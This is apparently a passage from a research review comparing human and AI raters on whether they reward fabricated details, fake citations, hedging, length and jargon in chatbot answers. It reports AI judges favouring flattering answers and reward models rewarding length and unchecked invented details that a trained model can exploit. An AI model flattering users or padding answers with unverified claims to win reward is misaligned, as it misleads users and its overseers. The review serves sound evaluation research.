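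The test is also limited because AI models made its labels. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both labeled an invented detail as correct, the answer containing it would count as accurate, and a rater would earn a point for choosing it. *RM-Bench* (2024), which also tests reward models on planted factual errors, reduced this risk by having people check both the accurate and the inaccurate answers. Only 183 of its 519 questions about world knowledge passed.

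### Invented references

Ye and colleagues directly tested how fabricated references affect AI judges. They took 150 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets and had a language model add an invented reference to one answer in each pair. Six judges compared each pair before and after the change. Judges sometimes change their verdicts for no apparent reason, so the researchers also measured how often each judge repeated its verdict on unchanged pairs.

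| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, invented reference added | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | −24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | −13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | −12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | −8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | −1.0 |

The first column of percentages comes from a larger set of 439 pairs, so the smallest differences may not be meaningful. But an invented reference changed about a quarter of ChatGPT's verdicts beyond the usual noise. GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model in the test, did much worse than GPT-4 Turbo, so resistance to fake references didn't improve with every release.

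The table counts changed verdicts in both directions, so a judge that switched away from an answer because its reference was fake would look the same as one that switched to it because of the reference. In the cases the researchers describe, judges gave citations as a reason for preferring an answer, so most of the changes probably favoured the fabrication. But without a win rate, we can't say how many did.

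Invented web addresses changed fewer of the AI raters' verdicts than invented books or quotations, possibly because a web address adds little to an answer, while a book title or a quotation looks like further knowledge of the subject. Invented links did impress people in Li and Aral's experiment.

AI judges can often recognise this influence when asked about it. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 judging material and told them to look for possible biases. Both correctly identified the appeal to authority 84% of the time. This suggests that a warning in the prompt might help, although recognising an appeal to authority isn't the same as recognising that a reference is fake.

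### Noticing a flaw and choosing the answer anyway

An AI judge can also describe what is wrong with an answer and still prefer it. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared judges that saw two answers together and picked one with judges that scored each answer separately, where the higher score determined the preference. It used 319 pairs from LLMBar, a test in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. The flaws are failures to follow instructions, so any lesson about fabrication is by analogy.

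All five judges picked the right answer less often when they compared answers side by side than when they scored each one separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 36.1%, and GPT-4o's fell from 87.8% to 85.9%.

The researchers then had a judge list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, and read 100 of the explanations that had ended in a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weakness of the bad answer but gave it too little weight. If judges treat invented details in the same way, one could remark that a statistic looks doubtful and still choose the answer that contains it, and better memory wouldn't prevent this.

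Jeong and colleagues suspect that a direct comparison draws attention to superficial differences, such as fluency. Asking the judge for an explanation first didn't solve the problem, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 83.1%. Having the judge assess each answer separately, then choose between them using both assessments, worked better. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, although GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points over a plain comparison.

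Separate scoring has its own drawbacks. On 1,131 human judgments of more typical answers from the MT-Bench test, GPT-4o agreed with people 69.4% of the time when it compared answers but only 52.3% when it scored them separately. This may be partly because judges often give several answers the same rating, as Malik and colleagues also noticed. A judge that sees one answer at a time also can't notice contradictions between answers, such as different dates for the same event, which are a useful clue to fabrication because at least one answer must be wrong.

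### Hedged answers

Hedging is only a cue, but penalizing it increases the incentive to invent an answer, whether the rater is an AI or a human.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers to factual questions and added expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", or of certainty, without changing the content. Five AI judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their plain form but only 73.7% with hedges. Llama 3 8B dropped from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers.

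People who did the same task on a sample of 100 questions were almost equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%). The AI judges did worse on hedged answers even though they were given the correct answer, so poor memory can't explain the drop.

In a separate test, closer to how raters produce preference data, judges had no reference answer and had to pick the correct one of two responses to the same instruction. GPT-4o was right 93.3% of the time when neither response was hedged, but 88.3% when only the correct one was. Llama 3 8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, choosing the wrong response more often than the correct one. The judges also slightly penalized expressions of certainty, and plain statements did best. Older human preference data shows the same order.

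Hedges can outweigh a real difference in quality. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it preferred them only 22.8% of the time.

The human participants' indifference to hedges doesn't contradict the older preference data, because the participants had reference answers and were marking correctness. The larger AI judges were less sensitive to hedges on average, so the effect may be smaller in current models.

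### Length, confidence and jargon in reward models

Early reward models relied heavily on answer length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on the human preference data from WebGPT. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and the reward went up. But when the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. The resulting chatbot beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the one trained with the real reward model. AI judges made these comparisons, and they may also have favored longer answers.

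This result is especially disappointing for WebGPT because its raters had checked whether each claim had support before giving their verdict. Their choices should have contained some information about accuracy, but the reward model seems to have learned little of it. It predicted the raters' choices 61.5% of the time. When the researchers balanced the training data to remove the advantage of longer answers, this fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Length mattered less for technical questions from Stack Exchange, where about half of the gain in reward was unrelated to length.

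Invented details make an answer longer, so a reward model that favours length will tend to favour them too.

Reward models also respond to stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and a score of 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was bad. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the models probably didn't learn this directly from raters' choices. The test is artificial, since chatbots seldom end an answer with a confidence score, but the result fits the bias against hedged answers in *One Bias After Another*.

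*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared preferences like these with human choices. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one cue at a time, such as length or jargon, and keep everything else the same. For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

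Reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. Reward models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 20.9% of the time. The people in these two tests had to justify every choice in writing, which probably made them more careful than someone voting on a public website. The rewritten answers were also meant to be longer without being more useful, whereas longer answers in ordinary use often contain more information.

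The length test may also measure whether reward models favour invented details, though the researchers didn't intend it to. They told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else. But in the published example, GPT-4o expanded a sentence about the benefits of exercise by adding a recommendation to do at least 30 minutes a day and a claim that exercise lowers levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Both details may well be true, but a reward model that favours the longer version is rewarding them without having checked them.

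AI raters don't simply reward detail. On questions about language-technology research, reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, far more often than the human judges, who were three of the study's own researchers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements attract fewer penalties because they are harder to prove false. The vague answers also touched on more aspects of each topic, and that breadth may have raised their scores. If so, a long list of made-up examples might raise an answer's score more than a single made-up figure would.

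The three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also differed from people most on length and vagueness. They favored flattery much more, choosing the answer that agreed more with the user about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The reward models' behavior comes partly from their training data. All four were trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several existing preference datasets. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. This slight preference is reasonable, because jargon in real answers often comes with expertise. But when the researchers changed only the jargon, people mostly rejected it, while the reward models still chose it almost half the time. After they added training pairs in which the answer with exaggerated features lost, that rate fell to about 23%, close to the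 human figure. Reward models could favor invented details for a similar reason, since specific details in the training data probably came, in most cases, from a model with accurate information on the subject.

The choice of preference data also affects how well a reward model rejects factual errors. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five starting models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested how often they picked the accurate answer out of four. The reward models trained on the Skywork data did so 60% to 63% of the time, while those trained on the Tulu data, in which GPT-4o had made all the choices, did so 69% to 75% of the time. The higher scores may not be due to the AI-made choices, because the Tulu collection is more than three times as large (270,000 pairs against 80,000) and GPT-4o also helped to label the test. A reward model that had learned GPT-4o's judgments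 would have an advantage on that test even where GPT-4o was wrong.

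## Human and AI raters compared on the same pairs of answers

In most of the research so far, people and AI raters judged different answers to different questions, so the results can't show which group rewards fabricated details more often. In two studies, both groups judged the same pairs of answers. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo penalised serious errors more than people did. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that people penalised mismatched citations but four other AI judges didn't. Neither study compared answers that differed only in a planted fabrication, so the researchers had to infer statistically what the raters were reacting to.

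### Errors in ordinary chatbot answers

Li and colleagues sampled a little over 5,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with a single question and a clear winner, across ten types of request plus a group of unsafe requests. They then asked 32 language models which answer in each pair "better addresses the user's query". The prompt didn't mention accuracy, so the models, like Chatbot Arena's visitors, had no instructions on how much errors should count.

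To explain the choices, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the most advanced models, rate both answers in every pair on 29 properties, such as friendliness, formatting and relevance. Three of the properties were counts of minor, moderate and severe errors. A minor error barely affects whether the answer is correct, while a severe one makes it totally wrong. Besides factual errors, the counts included contradictions of the request, bad arithmetic and broken code. The researchers left out pairs that GPT-4 Turbo reported it couldn't reliably check.

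Each property got a value φ of +1 if answer A did better on it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were level. Logistic regression then found the weights α that best reproduced a rater's choices through the formula

P(A preferred) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉))]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap built out of properties. The regression was Bayesian, which here means that it assumed at the outset that each weight was probably close to zero and needed evidence to move it. If A is better on one property and level on all the others, the formula gives the chance that A wins for that reason alone. A value of 50% means that the property makes no difference. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each type of request. These are the averages for having fewer errors:

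| Fewer errors of this kind | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |

The 62.9% for people corresponds to a score gap of about 0.53, and the 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to a gap of about 1.16, so severe errors lowered an answer's score roughly twice as much with GPT-4 Turbo as with people. These gaps reflect both how often raters noticed the errors and how much they penalized the ones they noticed.

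The bottom row may matter most for fabrication, since many invented details are small. In an example published by Li and colleagues, a user asked for a day's itinerary in Paris on Saturday 11 June, and one chatbot added the year 2021, when 11 June was a Friday. GPT-4 Turbo labelled this a minor error. On average, neither people nor GPT-4 Turbo measurably penalised minor errors. However, these errors were relatively rare, averaging 0.23 per answer compared with about 0.6 each for moderate and severe errors, and the regression tends to leave a weight near zero when there is less evidence.

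The same example shows how hard it is to tell which fault decided a vote. The chatbot that added the year also described two restaurants as vegan bakeries in Montmartre. GPT-4 Turbo marked both descriptions as wrong, one as a severe factual error, and the user picked the other chatbot's itinerary. But the rejected itinerary also included a museum, which the user had asked to avoid, and scheduled dinner twice, so the user could have rejected it without knowing that the restaurant descriptions were wrong.

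Another of the 29 properties, how much information an answer seems to contain, comes close to measuring the credit for invented details. GPT-4 Turbo scored each answer on this property, with instructions to go by first impressions and ignore inaccuracy. Li and colleagues list the three most favoured properties for 16 overlapping groups of requests. Seeming informative is among the three in six groups for people and in five for GPT-4 Turbo. Because the regression also includes the error counts, both kinds of rater gave credit for seeming informative on top of any credit for being right.

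People and GPT-4 Turbo differed more on errors. Fewer severe errors was among the three properties GPT-4 Turbo favoured most in all 16 groups, and among people's top three in 12. The exceptions were advice, code, functional writing (such as emails and job applications) and requests in which the user had expressed an opinion. In that last group, people most favoured answers that supported their opinion.

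### The judge that also labelled the errors

GPT-4 Turbo's own labels determined what counted as an error, which probably makes it look stricter than it is. If it missed a fabrication, it would neither label the error nor vote against the answer for it, so the results don't count the miss, and people get no credit for rejecting the fabrication. If it labeled a true statement as an error, it would probably vote against that answer too, and a visitor who knew better and chose the answer would seem insensitive to errors.

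Four of the researchers checked the labels on 50 randomly chosen pairs of answers. They agreed with 160 of the 188 errors that GPT-4 Turbo had marked (85%). They accepted every mark in 75 of the 100 answers and found no missed errors in 90. The true number of answers with no missed errors is probably lower than 90, because people reviewing an existing list of errors are likely to overlook some of the fabrications it leaves out.

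A rough calculation suggests that false alarms could account for much of the difference between people and GPT-4 Turbo. Suppose that 15% of the severe-error comparisons rested on errors that weren't real, and that in those cases people chose at random while GPT-4 Turbo always voted against the answer it had wrongly marked. If the percentages in the table are treated as simple shares of votes, people would then have avoided the real errors 65% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 72%. With 25% false alarms, the figures would be 67% and 68%. These assumptions are unfavorable to GPT-4 Turbo, but the check on the labels doesn't rule them out.

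The other 31 models are a cleaner comparison because they had no part in the labelling. The strictest scored 65.3% on severe errors, only 2.4 points above people. These models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and 30 open models with 6 to 72 billion parameters, so GPT-4 Turbo may have scored higher because it knew more. It may also have scored higher because it took part in the labelling. The study would have needed a second labeller, or people with access to sources, to separate these explanations.

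Some of the difference also comes from noise, because the human votes came from many visitors with different tastes, and their disagreement pulls every weight towards zero. The fitted formula predicted 87% of GPT-4 Turbo's choices but only 78% of people's. Consistency doesn't explain the whole difference, however, because the formula also predicted about 84% of the choices of Qwen-72B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, and that model was no more than 2.4 points stricter than people on severe errors.

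The weights do seem to reflect the judges' actual preferences. The researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to write answers with the three properties a given judge favoured most, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged, the win rate rose from 50% to 82%. When GPT-4 Turbo itself judged, it rose only to 51%. Asking for the three least favoured properties lowered it to 22%. A model can't avoid factual errors just by being told to, so these changes probably come more from style and content than from accuracy.

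Kim and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* and included hallucination as a factor, defined as the share of an answer's facts that are incorrect compared with the source. They ranked the factors by their influence on people and on eight models. When the models acted as judges, the closest match to people had a correlation of 0.82, but a model with that correlation could still differ greatly from people on any single factor. In a ranking of 13 factors, one factor could move seven places while the others kept their order, and Kendall's correlation, the researchers' default measure, would still be 0.82. They used GPT-4o to identify the incorrect facts, and GPT-4o was also one of the judges, so the labelling problem comes up here too.

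### Penalties for admitting a limit

People in Li and colleagues' data clearly disliked it when a chatbot admitted a limit, which was among their three least favoured properties in 14 of the 16 groups of requests. It was among GPT-4 Turbo's bottom three in only four groups: creative writing, unclear requests, messages that expressed feelings, and a miscellaneous group. GPT-4 Turbo thus seems to have penalised this less, although admitting a limit was never among its top-ranked properties.

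However, the property covers several kinds of statement. A chatbot could admit a limit by saying that it had no internet access, that it had made a mistake, or that it couldn't do what the user wanted. People disliked such admissions especially strongly after unsafe requests, where the chatbot was often refusing on principle and may have known the answer.

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) separated these cases. The study compared users' votes on 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena with the judgments of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. In a technical refusal, the model cites a limitation, such as a lack of current data, as its reason for not answering, while in an ethical refusal it cites harm or rules. In a disclaimer, the model mentions the limitation or concern but still tries to answer. The table shows how many percentage points each took off an answer's win rate,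 after controlling for the answer's length, how closely it matched the question, and the same features of the opposing answer.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical refusal | −20.0 | −19.8 | −29.4 |
| Technical disclaimer | −9.0 | −5.6 | −12.4 |
| Ethical refusal | −32.2 | −11.5 | −23.2 |
| Ethical disclaimer | −6.3 | −4.9 | −10.6 |

GPT-4o penalised ethical refusals much less than users did, but it penalised technical refusals just as heavily, and Llama penalised them more. GPT-4 Turbo's apparent tolerance in the earlier study may therefore have come largely from ethical refusals. On this evidence, a model that admits it doesn't know a fact fares little better with an AI judge than with a human one. Some of the refusals must have lost fairly to correct answers, but Pasch didn't check whether the competing answers were true, so we can't tell how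 many lost to invented ones.

### Citations in answers to scientific questions

Hou and colleagues studied more expert raters and answers that included references. They used 12,249 pairs judged by researchers on SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, where 31 annotators with PhD-level training compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The AI judges were three general-purpose open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B) and Skywork-Critic 70B, a model trained to judge answers. The AI judges' prompt listed relevance, accuracy, clarity and "appropriate use of citations".

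The researchers measured how diverse an answer's citations were as well as how many there were. Their measure of diversity is Shannon entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the citations that go to source i. An answer that cites the same paper ten times scores 0, and one that divides its citations equally among four papers scores 2. For ResearchQA, they also counted mismatches, meaning a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites.

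They then fitted a regression to each rater's choices. For SciArena, the regression also controlled for subject, question type and the models that wrote the answers, so that features common in a popular model's answers wouldn't be mistaken for the reasons people preferred them. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its advantage on a feature grows by one standard deviation. Values in parentheses weren't statistically significant.

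| | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena: citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| SciArena: number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
| SciArena: length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| ResearchQA: citation diversity | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | (+4.4) | (+0.3) |
| ResearchQA: number of citations | −6.5 | (+0.7) | (+1.5) | (−0.7) | (−2.3) |
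| ResearchQA: mismatched citations | −10.1 | (+0.1) | (−2.3) | (+0.4) | (+1.2) |
| ResearchQA: length | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | (+2.0) |

In both datasets, people preferred answers that cited a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total. SciArena's original analysis found that the number of citations hardly mattered, but it didn't separate number from diversity of sources. The AI judges on SciArena gave diversity several times as much weight as the researchers did. Citing an invented source makes an answer's sources look more diverse, so a judge that can't tell whether the source exists would presumably reward it.

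Human and AI raters differ most clearly in the row for mismatched citations. The human estimate, based on 169 pairs, is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of −17.0 to −3.2 points. That interval overlaps slightly with those for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but a rough test that treats the estimates as independent still suggests a real difference between people and three of the judges, with Gemma borderline.

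A mismatch between the text and the reference list may mean that a model invented a source and left it off the list, or only that it misnumbered a real one. Anyone can spot a mismatch by comparing the two, without knowing the subject or opening a paper. The judges had both the text and the list, and their prompt told them to consider how each answer used citations.

The main confound in the comparison is that the people could open the cited sources, while the AI judges saw only the text. Raters can find a mismatch from the text alone, but someone who wants to read the paper behind citation 14 will soon discover that there is no entry 14. A judge that can't open sources has less reason to look up the number. Access may also have let people catch other problems, such as papers that didn't support the claims, and answers with mismatches may have had more of those problems. The study doesn't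 record how often anyone opened a source.

ResearchQA has a second possible confound. Every pair compares answers from the same two models, and the regression doesn't include which model wrote each answer. If one model produced most of the mismatches and people disliked its answers for some other reason, the regression could wrongly attribute that dislike to the mismatches. Hou and colleagues stress that their results are correlations.

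### What happened when the researchers altered the references

To test causes more directly, Hou and colleagues changed the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left the text of the answer alone. They made four kinds of change in separate tests:

- they replaced every publication year with a future one;
- they replaced every year with a random wrong year from the past;
- they shuffled the words in each title;
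- they swapped the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links.

The first three changes made all four judges less likely to choose the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points, so their indifference to mismatches can't be because they ignored the reference list. Swapping the links reduced this likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for only two judges, Gemma and Skywork. Of the four changes, only swapping the links leaves every title and date correct, and anyone who clicked a swapped link would notice it.

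Every judge penalised random past years more than future ones, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. This is surprising, because a future date is an obvious error that a judge can recognise without having heard of the paper. If the judges had mainly been checking whether the references could be real, they should have penalised the future dates more.

One possible explanation is that random past years made the references look old. A judge that favors recent research would mark down a list full of old papers but might not penalize one that looked brand new. This is only a guess, since none of the judges had a significant preference for newer citations on SciArena. Another possible explanation is that the judges had learned when some of the papers came out, or could detect that a date was too early for its title, such as 1987 for a paper on chatbots. A future date might conflict less with what a model has learned,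 since models often process papers newer than their training data. The experiment can't distinguish the first explanation, which involves only a surface cue, from the second, which would be a kind of checking.

Many verdicts changed among the pairs where a judge had preferred the original answer in both orders of presentation. Shuffled titles made the judge switch in at least one order for 36% to 46% of these pairs, and random past years did so for 37% to 67%, depending on the judge.

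These tests don't show how a judge would treat a single convincing fake. The researchers altered every reference in the list, and shuffled titles look like gibberish, whereas a language model's invented references usually have sensible titles and plausible dates. A judge could easily penalise garbled references and still reward convincing ones, as some judges tested by Ye and colleagues apparently did. The researchers also didn't try a harmless change, such as a different citation style, which would have shown how much the judges dislike anything unusual. No people took the altered tests, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

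### Why the two studies can both be right

The two studies seem to disagree about which kind of rater is stricter, but they tested different people, different judges and different faults.

| | Li and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | visitors to a public website | researchers and PhD-level annotators |
| AI judges | GPT-4 Turbo and 31 weaker models | four open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters |
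| Faults | wrong facts, ignored requests, bad arithmetic, broken code | citations that don't match the reference list |
| Access to sources | none provided to either | people only |
| Stricter rater | GPT-4 Turbo | people |

GPT-4 Turbo could find many factual errors from memory, while the human raters it was compared with were visitors who had no particular reason to check. In the second study, the people knew the field and could follow the references. Memory helped the AI judges little there, because knowing science doesn't reveal that entry 14 is missing. The same rater can catch many errors in well-known facts but few in references.

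The two studies' results for AI judges are even closer than they appear in the table. The judges in the citation study were open models, newer than the larger open models in the Chatbot Arena study but similar in size. None of the open models in the Chatbot Arena study was much stricter than people about severe errors. The only AI judge that was, GPT-4 Turbo, had also labelled the errors.

Together, the studies suggest that a strong AI judge is more likely to reject a false statement about something widely documented than a casual voter is, and that a specialist who can open the references is more likely to reject an answer with defective citations than a mid-sized AI judge is. The advantage in the citation study probably belongs to experts, or to people with access to the sources, rather than to people in general, because ordinary visitors to Search Arena gave irrelevant citations almost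 as much credit as supporting ones. Neither study compared specialists with strong AI judges on facts.

Many fabrications fit neither case. A small town's budget, for example, isn't widely documented, and an invented statistic about it may come without a citation. Both human and AI raters would probably miss such a statistic most of the time, and the evidence on apparent richness suggests that both would give it some credit.

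### Newer judges

No published study appears to directly compare people with the frontier models of late 2026 on pairs of answers with known fabrications. GPT-4 Turbo is three years old, and newer models have far more factual knowledge, which probably helps most with well-documented subjects.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) comes closest to testing this question directly. It compares human votes with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers. Each model agreed with people about 70% of the time and with the other two models about 82% of the time. However, the researchers removed every prompt that called for a factually correct answer, because correctness would have dominated the choices, and this limits what the comparison can show about fabrication.

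The remaining evidence is about taste. Wedgwood and colleagues used a method that finds recurring differences between answers without anyone naming them in advance. One difference was whether answers focused on concrete structures and measurable processes or embraced flexibility or uncertainty. All three models leaned towards the concrete answers, while people leaned slightly the other way. If this preference carries over to factual questions, the models would give even more credit to invented details they fail to detect. But it may not carry over, because advice can be concrete without containing any factual claims.

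Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only rater, human or AI, that tended to prefer an answer mentioning an AI's limitations over one that expressed a personal stance without a disclaimer.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, came closer to separating whether judges detect fabricated details from how much they penalize them, though mainly for AI judges. They asked 21 models to choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs and, in separate prompts, to compare the same answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and factual accuracy. The attribute comparisons correspond roughly to detection, and the weight a judge gives each attribute when choosing an answer corresponds roughly to the penalty.

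When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on the average attribute 85.9% of the time. They agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so judges often disagree about which answer is more accurate. They agreed on which answer had more hallucinations 89.2% of the time. However, the researchers counted a comparison only if each judge gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order changed, and perhaps judges met that condition for hallucinations mainly in obvious cases.

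The judges also weighted attributes differently. When two judges agreed on every attribute on which both made a clear judgement, and there were at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Gemma 3 27B, one of the judges that didn't significantly penalise mismatched citations, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A judge with those weights could detect a fabrication and still choose the answer because it was more empathetic.

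Cao and colleagues also had seven people judge 23 of the cases. They agreed on the attributes 92.3% of the time but on the winner only 62.1% of the time, so people, too, seem to disagree more about how much each attribute matters than about the attributes themselves. Twenty-three cases are too few to estimate how much weight people give to factual accuracy. Asking people the same questions about a few thousand pairs, with the fabrications identified in advance, would show how often both kinds of rater detect fabrications and how much they penalize them.

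## How access to the source changes a rater's judgment

Unequal access to sources complicates the comparison by Hou and colleagues. One way to measure the effect of access is to compare each kind of rater's judgments with and without the means to check.

Raters have roughly four levels of access to the source. A rater with no source can judge only from memory and how the answer looks. A rater who can get the source on request, such as through a link or a search tool, has to decide to use it, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. If the document or image is already on the screen, the rater still has to find the passage and make the comparison. If someone has already matched the claim to its passage, the rater only has to compare the two. Raters should catch more fabricated details with each step removed, but a rater who relies on a ready-made match also inherits any mistakes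 in it.

### AI judges that can search the web

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) introduces an AI judge that can check facts online, run code and verify calculations. A language model first answers a few questions about each of the two responses being compared, such as whether running code would help evaluate it, and its answers determine which tools the judge uses. If no tool seems useful for either response, an ordinary AI judge chooses between them. If a tool seems useful for only one, the system picks at random between using the tools and using the ordinary judge.

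To check facts, the system splits a response into single claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the building. It then searches the web, by default up to three times per claim, and a language model decides whether the results support the claim. Finally, a language model is given the question, both responses and the results of all the checks, and picks the better response. The system does not check whether the web pages are reliable.

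The researchers tested this on 100 questions that call for long factual answers. GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers then changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one of them, which is close to planting fabricated details. A judge scored a point for choosing the answer without the planted errors.

| Judge (all using GPT-4o) | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
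| Asked simply for the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| Given long instructions and told to write its own answer first | 78% | 80% |

With a simple prompt, fact-checking raised accuracy by 18 points. The longer prompt alone raised it by 15 points without a source, and adding the tools to it gained only 2 more. GPT-4o could evidently reject many of the planted errors without looking anything up, but didn't when asked only which answer was better. The questions probably made this easier, since the published example is about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, which is well documented. Search should matter more for obscure subjects, which this test didn't examine separately.

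The scores with tools may also be a little too low. GPT-4o mini could have made mistakes in the answers that were supposed to be accurate, and the researchers corrected only the obvious ones they noticed. A fact-checker that found the remaining mistakes would sometimes have lost a point for doing so.

Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the rest of the system, and its accuracy stayed about the same or got worse on every dataset they tried. With the longer prompt, it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Being able to look up sources therefore helped this 2024 model little until the system made it go through the claims one at a time. Newer models use tools far more competently, so the same test might well come out differently today.

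The full system could run up to 60 searches to choose between two answers containing ten claims each. It was less accurate than the ordinary judges by up to about 2 points on general chat and safety questions, where fact-checking mostly doesn't apply, and by up to 9 points on simple coding tasks. On hard arithmetic problems, the judge with the longer prompt and no tools beat every version with tools.

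The researchers read 30 of the system's mistakes on the general questions. In nine, it had used the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one when it should have chosen the refusal. In 18 cases, including some of those nine, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

### AI judges with a reference answer

Giving a rater a reference answer is close to the highest level of access, because somebody has already found the relevant information and written it down. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested how much a reference answer helps. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions and answers on subjects such as the accounting treatment of leases, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench test. Six models answered all the questions. Experts then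 marked each model's answer as incorrect if any part was wrong, and correct otherwise.

Five of the models also judged pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. The prompt asked only which was correct, so the results measure how well the judges detected errors, not how much weight they gave them. Each judge worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. The researchers also knew which questions each judge had answered correctly itself.

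The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: expert's | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own answer | Couldn't answer: expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
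| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o couldn't answer a question, it wasn't much better than chance at telling which of two other answers was right. A kappa of 0.30 would mean 65% agreement, and 0.83 about 92%, if the two outcomes were equally common and there were no ties. Judges here could also call a tie, so these percentages are approximate. Providing the expert's answer closed most of the gap, and a small model with that answer could judge better than GPT-4o without it.

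Most of these questions involve a calculation or a rule to apply, so many of the errors must be reasoning mistakes rather than inventions. But a judge that doesn't know the right figure has the same problem when the figure is invented.

Having a judge write its own answer first also has limits. This seemed to help GPT-4o with the planted errors in the search experiment, presumably because it could recall many of the facts. In Krumdick and colleagues' data, a judge's own answer improved its verdicts on questions it could answer. On questions it couldn't, none of the five judges did better with its own answer than without one, and GPT-4o may have done worse, though the margins of error overlap.

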